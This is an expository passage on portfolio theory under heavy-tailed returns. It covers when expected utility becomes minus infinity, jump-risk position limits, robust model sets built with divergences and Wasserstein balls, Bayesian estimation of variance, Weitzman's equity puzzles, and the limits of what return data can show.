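Continuous rebalancing makes this possible. Suppose an investor with wealth of 100 borrows another 100 and holds 200 in stock, so π = 2. After a fall of 1%, the stock is worth 198 and wealth is 98, so the investor sells 2 of stock and repays part of the loan to return to π = 2. After 69 such falls, the price has halved and the investor still has about 25, whereas halving in one step would have left nothing.

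The protection requires trading at every instant. If an investor rebalances once a day, or even once a second, a lognormal price has a positive probability of halving between two trades. With π = 2 and γ of 1 or more, expected utility is therefore −∞ for any finite number of trading dates and becomes finite only in the continuous limit.

### What jumps change

Real prices do sometimes move a long way between trades. Liu, Longstaff and Pan (2003), in *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Event Risk*, model an investor who trades continuously while the price occasionally jumps. A jump changes wealth before the investor can react, so the only way to guarantee solvency is to avoid positions that a single jump could ruin. If the largest possible fall is d and the largest possible rise is u, both as fractions of the price, the share in the stock must satisfy

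−1/u < π < 1/d.

If prices can fall by up to 25%, the share of wealth invested must stay below 4, and if they can fall by up to 50%, it must stay below 2. If jumps can be of any size, the investor can neither borrow nor sell short.

These limits hold however rare the jumps are, and they affect investors with low risk aversion most. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an investor with γ = 0.5 would hold 6.22 times wealth in stock if there were no jumps. If the price falls by 90% once a century on average, the best holding is 1.09 times wealth, just below the limit of 1.11. For an investor with γ = 5, the same jumps reduce the best holding from 0.62 to 0.31 times wealth.

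The upper limit on price rises matters to short sellers. On 23 November 2026, leveraged products betting against the chipmaker Nvidia lost up to 92% after its shares surged, Hedgeweek reported in *Nvidia rally triggers losses of up to 92% for leveraged short funds*. With π = −3, a sudden rise of a third wipes out the investor's wealth, and a rise of about 31% loses 92% of it. Ehsan (2026), in *This 3x Short Nvidia Fund Collapsed By 92% in One Day*, attributes the failure of one fund's safeguards to the timing of a market opening.

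Liu and colleagues also calculate what happens to an investor who ignores jumps. They found eight months between 1802 and 2000 in which US stocks fell by 20% or more, which suggests a fall of about 25% every 25 years. Because US history may have been unusually lucky, they also consider a fall of 50% once a century, which is the case shown in the table. The cost is the fraction of initial wealth that an investor who allows for jumps could give up and still be as well off as one who ignores them.

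| γ | Share in stock, ignoring jumps | Best share with jumps | Cost of ignoring jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 1.86 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.31 | 1.40 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 30.5% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 6.3% |

The first two rows have the problem of range again. The share exceeds the limit of 2, so one jump can ruin the investor and expected utility is −∞.

Heavy tails can make expected utility −∞ even when ruin is impossible. When Liu and colleagues let volatility jump to 70% along with the price, the investor with γ = 3 and a share of 1.56 also loses 100%, although that share is well below the limit. One price jump leaves 22% of wealth, which multiplies the disutility by about 21. If jumps arrived independently at a constant rate, the probability of n jumps would fall faster than 21ⁿ grows. In this model, however, the rate of jumps is proportional to the variance, so a rise in volatility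 to 70% increases the rate from one a century to about one every four years until volatility subsides. This makes runs of jumps more likely, and wealth ends close to zero often enough to make expected utility −∞.

An investor who considers a set of models must stay within the position limits of every model. Suppose one model allows jumps between −50% and +20%, which limits the share of wealth invested to between −5 and 2, and another allows jumps between −10% and +100%, which limits it to between −1 and 10. The investor must then keep the share between −1 and 2.

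Within these limits, a thicker tail need not change the best position much. *Tail Risk and Robust Portfolio Decisions* uses data from international stock markets to compare normally distributed jump sizes with a distribution that has the same mean and variance but a slowly decaying tail. CRRA investors who trust their model of jumps lose almost nothing by underestimating the tail. For investors who doubt that model, the thicker tail changes the portfolio substantially, and underestimating it is costly.

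## How do heavy-tailed models get into the model set?

Heavy-tailed models usually enter the set indirectly, when an investor starts from a reference model P that seems reasonable and includes every model within some distance of it. The set can then contain models under which every risky position has an expected utility of minus infinity, which few investors would include deliberately. Whether the worst case is finite depends on how the investor measures distance, and often the size of the allowed distance makes no difference.

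### A small weight on a heavy tail

Take a model Q under which some strategy has infinite expected disutility, and mix it with the reference model:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Under the mixture, an outcome comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise. The strategy's expected disutility is then (1 − ε)E_P[U⁻] + εE_Q[U⁻], which is infinite for every positive ε.

Meanwhile the mixture moves closer to P as ε shrinks. The most common measure of distance is relative entropy,

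D(Q|P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)],

the average under Q of the log-ratio of the two densities. It is zero if the models agree, and infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event that P rules out. Relative entropy is convex, so D(P_ε|P) is at most εD(Q|P).

Consider again the asset that gains ½ + Z per unit, where Z has symmetric power-law tails. If the tail index is 3 under P and 0.8 under Q, then D(Q|P) = log(0.8/3) + 3/0.8 − 1 = 1.43. A mixture that gives Q a weight of one in a thousand has a relative entropy of at most 0.0014, and one in a million brings it down to 0.0000014. Every relative-entropy ball around P, meaning the set of models with D(Q|P) ≤ r for some radius r, therefore contains a model that gives every non-zero position an expected utility of −∞. (Whether market data could exclude such a mixture is a separate question.)

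In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace mixtures like this to Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, in which the data come from the true distribution mixed with an arbitrary one. An investor whose model set contained all such mixtures, with any fixed weight ε above zero on the arbitrary distribution, would have to reject every strategy whose disutility has no upper limit.

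### Relative-entropy balls

Suppose expected utility is finite under P. Then the worst case over a relative-entropy ball around P is finite if exp(λU⁻) has a finite mean under P for some positive λ. Otherwise, it is −∞ at every positive radius.

The first half follows from Jensen's inequality, which gives

λE_Q[U⁻] − D(Q|P) ≤ log E_P[exp(λU⁻)]

for any model Q with finite relative entropy. Every model in the ball therefore satisfies

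E_Q[U⁻] ≤ (r + log E_P[exp(λU⁻)]) / λ,

so a single λ with a finite mean puts one finite bound on expected disutility across the whole ball.

For the second half, suppose the mean is infinite for every λ. Fix λ and build a model Q_n by making outcomes more likely in proportion to exp(λU⁻), while ruling out those with disutility above n. The scaling factor Z_n = E_P[exp(λU⁻); U⁻ ≤ n] grows without limit as n rises, and

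D(Q_n|P) = λE_{Q_n}[U⁻] − log Z_n.

Once Z_n exceeds 1, the expected disutility under Q_n is therefore more than 1/λ times the relative entropy of Q_n with respect to P. We can mix Q_n with P, giving Q_n as much weight as the radius r allows. For large n, the mixture has an expected disutility of at least r/λ. Since λ can be as close to zero as we like, expected disutility has no upper limit in the ball, however small r is.

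In *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2025) prove similar conditions for many other distances and risk measures. Whether each condition holds depends on the tails of the distance function, the risk measure and the reference model.

### Exponential utility with normal returns

The test gives a surprising result in a standard textbook case, where an investor with exponential utility holds φ units of an asset whose gain G is normal. Disutility is exp(−aw₀ − aφG), so the test involves the mean of an exponential of an exponential. For large losses, this double exponential grows far faster than the normal density declines, so its mean is infinite for every λ. Every non-zero position therefore has a worst-case expected utility of −∞ at any radius. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the entropic risk measure, the rescaled logarithm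 of expected exponential disutility.

With a mean gain of 5, a standard deviation of 20 and a = 0.01, an investor who trusts the normal model holds 1.25 units. A Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation has a relative entropy of only about 0.009 with respect to the normal model. The position has an expected utility of −∞ under this distribution and under every mixture that includes it.

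Logarithmic utility passes the test when, for example, an investor with wealth 1 holds only a stock whose log-return is normal, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%. Disutility is then the negative of the log-return, so its exponential has a finite mean. The worst model in the ball is another normal distribution, with its mean lowered by σ√(2r), where σ is the standard deviation and r is the ball's radius. At a radius of 0.005, the mean log-return falls from 5% to 3%. With power utility and γ above 1, disutility would be exponential in the log-return, and the worst-case expected utility would again be −∞.

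### Why a bound on the drift is different

Many continuous-time models use relative entropy without running into infinities, because they bound more than the total. Suppose Brownian motion B drives prices under the reference model. An alternative model adds a drift θ to it, so that

dB = θ dt + dB′,

where B′ is a Brownian motion under the alternative. In the Black–Scholes market this changes the growth rate from μ to μ + σθ and leaves the volatility alone. The relative entropy over a period of length T is half the expected value of the integral of θ².

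An investor can require |θ| to stay below some number κ at every moment and on every path. Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein took this approach in 2002. The p-th moment of the density ratio dQ/dP is then at most exp(p(p − 1)κ²T/2), so moments of every order are finite. By Hölder's inequality, the worst case is finite whenever U⁻ has a finite moment of some order above 1 under P. Exponential utility with normal gains meets this condition.

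A limit on relative entropy restricts only the average of θ². Rare paths contribute little to this average, so the drift can be close to zero on ordinary paths and enormous once the price has moved a long way. Such a drift can turn a normal distribution into one with power-law tails.

If the price has constant drift and volatility in money terms, setting κ = 0.1 over one year lowers the mean gain from 5 to 3 in the worst case. For the investor with a = 0.01, the best constant holding is then 0.75 units, which is worth as much as a sure gain of 1.1. The models allowed by κ = 0.1 all lie in the relative-entropy ball of radius 0.005. But that ball also contains an equal mixture of the normal and Student-t distributions above, whose relative entropy is below 0.0047. Every constant non-zero holding therefore has a worst-case expected utility of −∞ over the full ball.

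### Too permissive or too strict

Relative entropy belongs to a larger family of distances, the F-divergences,

D_F(Q|P) = E_P[F(dQ/dP)],

where F is convex and F(1) = 0. Choosing F(y) = y log y gives relative entropy. A polynomial divergence of order p > 1 uses a function that grows like y^p, so it penalises models much more heavily for making rare events more likely. The case p = 2 is the modified chi-squared distance.

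Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, examine which tails the models in each kind of ball can have. They sort models of a non-negative loss by how fast the logarithm of the density falls. In light-tailed models, such as the normal and exponential, it falls at least in proportion to the loss. In power-law models, it falls only in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. The lognormal distribution and Weibull distributions with a shape parameter below 1 lie in between.

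The first result is that shrinking the divergence ball around P does not exclude heavy-tailed models. If Q has a heavier tail than P and finite divergence from it, we can build a model that keeps P's density for losses up to a threshold M and uses a scaled-down copy of Q's tail beyond M. This model's divergence from P tends to zero as M rises, so it lies within a ball of any positive radius once M is large enough.

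They then show that if a model Q has finite entropy, its relative entropy from P is finite exactly when −log f has a finite average under Q, where f is the density of P. If the reference model P is normal, −log f grows like the square of the loss, so Q needs a finite second moment. If P is lognormal, −log f grows only like the square of the loss's logarithm, which has a finite average under every power law. The table applies this result, and a similar one for polynomial divergences, to familiar distributions.

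| Reference model of the loss | Tails in every relative-entropy ball | Tails in every ball of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | power laws with index above 2 | normal, with less than twice the variance |
| Exponential | power laws with index above 1 | exponential, with more than half the decay rate |
| Lognormal | all power laws | lognormal, with less than twice the log-variance |
| Power law with index 3 | all power laws | power laws with index above 1.5 |

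Relative entropy is too permissive for a lognormal model, because every ball around the model includes others with an infinite expected loss. Polynomial divergences are too strict, because no ball around a lognormal model includes a power law, and someone using a lognormal model might reasonably worry that the true distribution is a power law. Kruse and colleagues recommend relative entropy for light-tailed models and a polynomial divergence for power laws.

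That recommendation concerns expected losses. For expected utility, the relevant quantity is disutility, which is lognormal when utility is exponential and gains are normal. A problem that looks light-tailed therefore falls into the awkward middle class.

For polynomial balls of order p, the worst case is finite only if U⁻ has a finite moment of order p/(p − 1) under P. For the asset with tail index 3 and the utility function that falls linearly with losses, the worst case is finite if p is above 1.5 and −∞ otherwise. The condition can also fail for light tails. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the loss is exponentially distributed with a decay rate of 1.5, and disutility is the exponential of the loss. Expected disutility under the reference model is 3, but every ball of order 2 contains models whose tails decay at a rate of 0.9, and under these models expected disutility is infinite.

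Some well-known divergences make the worst-case expected loss infinite whenever the loss has no upper limit, even if the reference model is normal. Total variation, the Hellinger distance and Burg entropy all use a function F that grows no faster than a straight line, so moving a probability of 1% to a very large loss adds about the same divergence whether that loss is a thousand or a trillion. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a similar construction to show that the balls defined by these divergences let probability move to arbitrarily large losses.

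### Divergences made to fit the reference model

Kruse and colleagues propose filling the gap with a new family of divergences. The investor first chooses a number θ above 1, the order of the highest moment that alternative models must have. The function F is then designed so that D_F(Q|P) is finite roughly when the loss has a finite moment of order θ under Q. For a lognormal reference model with log-standard deviation σ, F grows like

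y · exp(θσ√(2 log y)),

which is faster than y log y but slower than any power of y above the first. For density ratios that are small, F stays equal to y log y.

Under mild conditions, these balls include power laws with an index above θ and exclude those with an index below it. Kruse and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected loss is finite for lognormal and Weibull reference models. The worst model is not a power law; for a lognormal reference model, its tail resembles that of a lognormal distribution whose log-variance is θ²/(θ² − 1) times as large, or 4/3 times when θ = 2.

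Kruse and colleagues take their numerical example from spacecraft safety, where engineers use Weibull distributions for the severity of solar particle events. They first choose the radius of a polynomial ball so that the worst-case mean is 10% above the reference mean. They then measure the new divergence between that worst-case model and the reference, and use it as the radius of a second ball, over which they recalculate the worst case. With a polynomial order of 1.1 and θ = 2.5, the worst-case mean rises from 10% to about 44% above the reference mean. In 15 of the 20 combinations they report, though, the increase is less than one percentage point.

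For a portfolio, the distribution of disutility also depends on the position. With exponential utility and normal gains of standard deviation s, disutility has a log-standard deviation of a|φ|s. If the investor fixes the divergence in advance, with θσ equal to a constant c, the worst case is finite only for positions smaller than c/(as). With a = 0.01, s = 20 and c = 0.5, the limit is 2.5 units. In effect, the ball includes models in which the probability of a loss falls exponentially with its size, at a rate of at least about 0.025 per unit. For the worst case to be finite, disutility must grow more slowly than that.

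Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2019), in *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models*, show that no single F-divergence suits every reference model, so some tailoring is unavoidable. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2021) later proposed a family of divergences that is easier to implement and flexible enough for broad classes of models. Jin and colleagues tailor the divergence to the risk measure as well as to the reference model.

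Another approach is to make assumptions that rule out the problem. In *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims Under Distributional Ambiguity*, Guan, Liang and Ma (2025) use divergence balls for an investor who will receive an uncertain payment, such as an insurance settlement. They assume that the payment is bounded and that utility is bounded for each size of payment. Exponential utility satisfies the second assumption because they do not let the investor's other wealth fall below zero.

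### Wasserstein balls

An F-divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outcome, and ignores how far apart different outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. Imagine the probability in P as a pile of sand that someone has to rearrange into the shape of Q, where moving an amount m over a distance d costs m·dᵏ. The Wasserstein distance of order k is

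W_k(P, Q) = (inf E[d(X, Y)ᵏ])^(1/k),

where X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing them.

A Wasserstein ball can include models with outcomes that the reference model P rules out, which is one reason to use it. Suppose P gives equal probability to each return in a historical sample. A relative-entropy ball around P contains only reweightings of those returns. Its worst case is therefore finite as long as none of them would ruin the investor, but it excludes every loss larger than the largest in the sample. A Wasserstein ball includes models with larger losses. Kruse and colleagues point out that it lacks some of the statistical justification for divergence balls.

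This distance limits how heavy the tails of models in the ball can be. If P has a finite k-th moment, so does every model in the ball, and Kuhn and colleagues use the triangle inequality to derive a common bound on these moments. A model with an infinite mean is infinitely far from one with a finite mean, so no mixture containing it can be in the ball.

The adversary's best alternative is to move a little probability a long way. In a ball of radius r, a probability of about (r/L)ᵏ can move a distance L. The extra expected disutility is that probability times the disutility at L, which stays bounded only if disutility grows no faster than Lᵏ. *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (2020) proves that this is exactly the dividing line: if P has a finite k-th moment and the radius is positive, the worst-case expected loss is finite if and only if

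loss at x ≤ c(1 + d(x, x₀)ᵏ) for all x,

for some constant c and some fixed point x₀.

Exponential utility fails this test for every k. With a = 0.01, one unit of the asset, starting wealth 0 and a ball of order 2 and radius 1, moving a probability of one in a million to a loss of 1,000 adds about 0.02 to expected disutility. Moving a probability of one in four million to a loss of 2,000 adds about 120, and moving one in nine million to a loss of 3,000 adds more than a million.

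The utility function with linear losses passes for every k. With k = 1, holding φ units scores exactly r|φ| less in the worst case than under the reference model. At a tail index of 3 and a radius of 0.1, one unit therefore scores 0.12 instead of 0.22. No single model produces this worst case, because the adversary can always do slightly better by moving less probability further out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) gives growth conditions under which a worst-case model exists.

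The result also depends on whether the investor measures distance between models in log-returns or in prices. With log-returns, a logarithmic investor who holds only stock has a finite worst-case expected utility. With prices, moving a small probability to a price near zero adds little to the distance, but log W falls without limit as that price approaches zero, so the worst case is −∞ at every positive radius.

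### Parameter intervals

An older approach fixes the shape of the distribution and varies only its parameters. If gains are normally distributed with a mean between 3 and 7 and a standard deviation between 15 and 25, the worst model for a buyer has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 25. An exponential investor with a = 0.01 then holds 0.48 units, which is worth as much as a sure gain of 0.72. No model in the set has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Adding mixtures does not change this, because a mixture of normal distributions can have a power-law tail only if their means or standard deviations have no upper limit.

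However, the intervals must be bounded. Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues give an example in which the price moves up or down by σ each period, plus a drift μ. σ lies in an interval, but μ can be any real number. With one trading period and a utility function that is finite at all wealth levels, every non-zero holding then has a worst-case expected utility of −∞, although no model in the set has a heavy tail. An interval for the tail index itself can have the same effect if it includes values at which expected disutility is infinite.

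The next table compares the four kinds of set for a fixed, non-zero position. The parameter intervals cover location and scale only. The Wasserstein distance is of order 1 and is measured in gains for the first two rows and in log-returns for the others.

| Investor and reference model | Relative entropy | Polynomial, order 2 | Wasserstein | Bounded parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, normal gain | −∞ | finite | −∞ | finite |
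| Linear losses, power-law gain with index 3 | −∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Logarithmic, fully invested, normal log-return | finite | finite | finite | finite |
| Power with γ > 1, fully invested, normal log-return | −∞ | finite | −∞ | finite |
| Exponential, shares bought without borrowing, normal log-return | finite | finite | finite | finite |

Every entry in the last row is finite because a buyer of shares cannot lose more than the purchase price. The "finite" entries for bounded parameters instead depend on the investor's assumption that the reference model is right about the tails. Obłój and Wiesel doubt that such parametric sets often capture the uncertainty an investor faces.

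### The set of all models

An investor who doesn't trust any particular model might include every model in the set. If the utility function is finite at all wealth levels, every strategy except the safe one then scores −∞, as before. Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues add that if wealth must stay non-negative, the safe strategy is the only admissible one, because any position would bankrupt the investor under some price process. Restricting the set to price processes without arbitrage changes neither result, since an arbitrage-free price process can still produce losses with an infinite mean.

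Ruling out negative prices makes some risky strategies admissible, but holding only cash still has a higher worst-case score. An investor who keeps part of their wealth in cash and buys shares with the rest would have a worst-case score equal to the utility of the cash part alone, because in some models the shares lose almost all their value.

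## Can market data rule out the models that cause the trouble?

Past returns can make a model look unlikely, but no finite record excludes every model under which a risky position has an expected utility of minus infinity. An investor has to assume something about the tails of the return distribution to exclude them all. This difficulty arises even if the investor is certain that log-returns are normal and only has to estimate their mean and variance.

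### Estimating a variance produces a heavy tail

Suppose the investor has seen n independent log-returns from a normal distribution with unknown mean and unknown variance V. Their sample average is x̄ and their sample variance is s². A Bayesian investor starts with a prior distribution over means and variances, updates it with the data, and then averages the normal distributions that remain possible, weighting each by its updated (posterior) probability. The result is the predictive distribution of the next log-return. With the standard uninformative prior, which gives some weight to every positive variance, its density is proportional to

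[1 + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1)(1 + 1/n)s²)]^(−n/2).

This is a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so its tails follow a power law with index n − 1. Even after 100 observations, when the index is 99, a fully invested CRRA investor with γ above 1 has an expected utility of −∞.

The infinity comes from very large variances. A known variance V would multiply expected disutility by exp((γ − 1)²V/2), which grows exponentially with V. The posterior density of V falls only like V^(−(n+1)/2), so the product of the two eventually grows without bound, whatever n is. With 100 annual returns, a sample volatility of 20% and γ = 3, larger variances contribute less until volatility reaches about 500% a year, and then contribute more. The posterior probability of a volatility that high is about 1 in 10¹¹⁸.

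A longer record makes the large variances that cause the trouble less probable but never rules them out, so expected utility is −∞ for every finite sample. With infinitely many observations, the investor would know V, the predictive distribution would be normal, and expected utility would be finite. An analyst who puts the sample variance into the normal formula is treating a long record as an infinite one, and so gets a finite number when the expected utility is actually −∞.

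Some investors avoid an expected utility of −∞. Anyone who keeps a little cash has a lower limit on utility, and a logarithmic investor needs only a finite mean log-return, which the predictive distribution has from the third observation onwards. For an exponential investor holding k assets with normal returns, *Bayesian Inference of the Multi-Period Optimal Portfolio for an Exponential Utility* (2017) builds the predictive distribution of wealth from two independent Student-t variables, with n − k and n − k + 1 degrees of freedom. Under that distribution, every non-zero position has an expected utility of −∞. A more informative conjugate prior changes the degrees of freedom, but the tails remain power laws.

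Not knowing the mean does much less damage. If the investor knows the variance and has a normal prior for the mean, the predictive distribution is normal. *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty* (2016) solves the problem of a CRRA investor who trades continuously while learning about growth rates in this way. For γ above 1 a solution exists at every horizon. For γ below 1 the value of the problem becomes +∞ if the horizon is too long. With one stock, the horizon must be shorter than

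γ/(1 − γ) · σ²/τ²,

where σ is the stock's volatility and τ the standard deviation of the prior for its growth rate. With γ = 0.5, a volatility of 20% and a τ of 5%, the limit is 16 years.

### Geweke's fragility and Weitzman's puzzles

Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* drew attention to the variance problem. Ñíguez and colleagues recount that one of its examples is an economy in which consumption really is lognormal, yet expected CRRA utility fails to exist once people learn about the distribution by Bayesian updating, whatever priors they begin with. But a prior that rules out all variances above some limit does keep expected utility finite.

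The economist Martin Weitzman reached similar results independently and turned them into an explanation of asset prices. Weitzman (2005), in *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, starts from three facts that the standard model of a growing economy fails to match. First, US stocks have returned about 7% a year and safe bills about 1%, a gap (the equity premium) of roughly 6%. In the model, the premium equals γ times the variance of consumption growth. Consumption growth has a standard deviation of about 2%, so with γ = 2 the premium should be 0.08%, and matching the data would take a γ of about 150. Second, the model predicts a safe interest rate of 5.9%, compared with the actual rate of about 1%. Third, it predicts that stock returns are as volatile as consumption growth, but their standard deviation is 17%.

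Weitzman kept the model but assumed that people must estimate the mean and variance of growth. To keep expected utility from being −∞, he gave them a prior that excludes variances above 1/δ. As δ tends to zero, the distribution of future growth approaches a Student-t and the equity premium grows without bound. Choosing δ suitably can therefore produce any positive premium.

No amount of data makes this choice irrelevant. For any fixed δ, the effect of the excluded variances disappears as the record gets longer, but for any record, however long, a small enough δ makes the effect as large as one likes. Weitzman concluded from this failure of uniform convergence that a belief about extreme variances, formed before seeing the data, influences prices forever. The published version, *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (Weitzman, 2007), calls the thickening of the tails permanent.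 Weitzman also cites a 1999 dissertation by Michael Schwarz as evidence that the effect is general. On his reading, Schwarz showed that a Bayesian's predictive distribution has an infinite moment-generating function in essentially any model whose conclusions do not depend on the units of measurement.

To model people who act as though growth had a standard deviation of 17%, Weitzman enters that figure in the formulas for a lognormal economy with a known variance. The resulting premium of 5.8% and safe rate of 0.2% appear to fit the data very well. Solving for δ itself gives a less tidy answer. With 100 years of data and γ = 2, the δ that yields a 6% premium also yields a safe rate of 0%, close to the observed 1%, but people's expected utility is then the same as if growth had a standard deviation of about 2%, not 17%.

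### How large a variance must investors fear?

Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010), in *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, rebuilt Weitzman's model with realistic priors about the volatility of consumption growth. Their version keeps expected utility and the moment-generating function of growth finite. They found that it can match the historical premium and safe rate only if people hold implausible beliefs about volatility.

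Weitzman's own formula shows how implausible the required prior is. The next table gives the highest volatility of annual consumption growth that the prior must allow to produce a 6% premium when γ = 2 and the sample volatility is 2%.

| Years of data | Highest volatility the prior must allow |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 500% |
| 100 | about 1,800% |
| 1,000 | about 6,100% |

If the prior instead stops at 100%, still fifty times the sample value, the premium after 100 years of data is about 0.08%, the same as if the variance were known. Yet the limits of 100% and 1,800% give the same probability of any given fall in consumption, to more than a hundred decimal places. Bakshi and Skoulakis likewise report that the implausible priors and the realistic ones imply nearly identical probabilities of a consumption disaster but opposite conclusions about asset prices.

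Weitzman thought that we can infer from asset prices which limit people have in mind. That is possible, but people would have to distinguish between beliefs that no consumption record could ever separate, and pay heavily for the difference. This makes his account of the equity premium harder to accept than his mathematics.

### Changing the distribution or the utility function

Ñíguez and colleagues propose to change the distribution instead of the prior. Their semi-nonparametric density for log-consumption is a normal density multiplied by a polynomial,

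g(x) = [1 + δ₁H₁(x) + … + δ_nH_n(x)] φ(x),

where φ is the standard normal density, the H's are fixed polynomials and the δ's are coefficients that determine the shape (they have nothing to do with Weitzman's δ). The polynomial can add skewness and make moderately extreme values more common. Its moment-generating function is exp(t²/2) · (1 + δ₁t + … + δ_ntⁿ), which is finite for every t, so expected CRRA utility exists for every γ. It still exists if people are unsure of the coefficients and have normal priors for them.

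They fitted this density to 598 monthly growth rates of US consumption between 1961 and 2011. The fitted density has a kurtosis (a measure of how prominent extreme values are) of about 6, compared with 3 for the lognormal and 12 for the data. Three observations account for much of the excess in the data. When they fitted a Student-t distribution, the degrees of freedom fell to 4, the lowest value they allowed.

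The repair works because φ falls faster than any polynomial grows, so the far tail is essentially as thin as a normal one. It also assumes that the scale of the distribution is known. If people had to estimate the variance with an uninformative prior, averaging over variances would bring the power-law tail back. The semi-nonparametric density describes observed returns sensibly, but it makes expected utility finite through an assumption about returns that people have not observed.

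Others argue that the problem is how CRRA utility behaves near zero wealth. With γ = 3 and utility −1/(2W²), falling from wealth 1 to one hundredth lowers utility by about 5,000, and falling to one millionth lowers it by 500 billion. No observed choice could support the second figure, which comes from extending a convenient formula far beyond the range where economists have tested it. Ñíguez and colleagues note that Geweke's result does not apply to bounded utility. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) goes further and derives necessary and sufficient conditions on the utility function for expected utility and expected marginal utility to stay finite under heavy tails. Changing the utility function is the most persuasive of the three replies because it does not depend on knowing the tail, although it requires the investor to say how bad ruin is.

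The same mathematics caused a dispute in climate economics. In 2009 Weitzman argued in his "dismal theorem" that uncertainty about catastrophic warming can make the expected marginal utility of future consumption infinite. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis would then justify almost any sacrifice today. William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently heavy and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay nearly everything it had to remove a tiny chance of extinction from any source, including asteroids, which no society does.

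### What return data show

So far the investor has assumed a normal distribution, and the heavy tail has come from estimation error. Actual daily returns look heavy-tailed even before anyone allows for that error. In 1999 Parameswaran Gopikrishnan and colleagues studied 8,686 daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1962 to 1996 and found tails consistent with a power law with an index of about 3. Shorter daily records for the Nikkei and Hang Seng indices gave similar values. A companion study of about 16,000 US companies, led by Vasiliki Plerou, found power-law indices between roughly 2.5 and 4.

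Only the extreme returns carry information about a tail, so even a long record gives an imprecise estimate of the tail index α. For the most common estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, the standard error is about α/√k, where k is the number of extreme returns used. The most extreme 1% of 8,686 returns is 87 observations. At α = 3, the standard error is 0.32 and a 95% band runs from about 2.4 to 3.6. The true band is wider because large moves cluster, so 87 of them contain less information than 87 independent draws.

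What such a band settles depends on how fast disutility grows. In the table, x is the size of a large negative log-return.

| Disutility grows like | Tail index needed | Expected disutility for an index of 2.4 to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x | above 1 | finite |
| x² | above 2 | finite |
| x³ | above 3 | finite or infinite |
| x⁴ | above 4 | infinite |
| exp((γ − 1)x), with γ > 1 | no index is high enough | infinite |

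A fully invested logarithmic investor is in the first row and can be fairly confident of a finite expected utility if the power law continues beyond the data with the same index. A fully invested CRRA investor with γ above 1 is in the last row, where the estimate makes no difference.

Doubting the power law does not help either. In 2005 Yannick Malevergne, Vladilen Pisarenko and Didier Sornette compared it with a stretched exponential, a Weibull-type tail that eventually falls faster than any power, using a century of daily Dow Jones returns. Far enough into the tail, the data could not distinguish the two. Expected utility is −∞ for γ above 1 under either tail, because a stretched exponential with a shape parameter below 1 still falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

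Measuring returns over longer periods makes the problem harder to see. Gopikrishnan and colleagues found that beyond about four days, the distribution of S&P 500 returns slowly approaches a normal one. As more independent power-law returns are added together, the middle of their sum's distribution looks increasingly normal, but the tail index stays the same and the power law shows up only in rarer outcomes. A histogram of monthly returns can therefore look close to normal while expected utility is still −∞.

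The data support a power law over the range they cover, but the infinite expected disutility comes entirely from extrapolating it far beyond that range. With a tail index of 3 and γ = 3, larger daily falls contribute less to expected disutility until they reach 86%, and the contributions grow only beyond that point. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a day in October 1987. If a daily log-return below −5% occurs once in 1,000 days, the power law implies a fall of 86% or more about once in 250,000 years of trading, whereas stock exchanges have existed for about four centuries.

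### What no record can show

A heavy tail can also hide completely. Take the mixture from the previous section, in which a heavy-tailed model with a weight ε of one in a million was enough to make expected disutility infinite. The chance that 10,000 independent observations, about 40 years of daily returns, include no draw at all from the heavy-tailed component is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 99%.

In those 99 cases out of 100 the data come entirely from the reference model, so any test that wrongly rejects the reference model 5% of the time will detect the mixture at most 6% of the time. The investor would need about 3 million days of data, or 12,000 years of trading, for a 95% chance of even one draw from the heavy-tailed component. That draw might well look ordinary, and a smaller ε would make the wait longer.

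Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out its three conditions on the class of distributions that the statistician considers possible:

1. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
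2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
3. Any mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class.

Under these conditions, no test of whether the mean equals a given value can be both reliable and useful. If a test wrongly rejects that value at most 5% of the time for every distribution with that mean, it also rejects it at most 5% of the time when the mean is different. Suppose a distribution with mean 0 is mixed with another whose mean is 1/ε, and the second has weight ε. The mixture has mean 1, but for any fixed sample size, if ε is small enough, the sample will almost certainly contain no draws from the second distribution. Confidence intervals for the mean fail for the same reason.

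Chen applies the argument to quantities that are never negative and shows that, without further restrictions, no finite sample gives a useful upper confidence bound on their mean. Disutility, U⁻(W), is never negative, so an investor who makes no assumption about the tails cannot use data to put a finite upper bound on a position's expected disutility. This holds even though the first condition already excludes every distribution with an infinite mean. An investor who knows that expected disutility is finite still cannot establish from returns alone that it is below any given number.

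Enough market data can show that a position is bad but not that it is safe, because the data can bound expected disutility only from below. An investor can find a lower bound by treating every loss above some level as equal to that level and then averaging.

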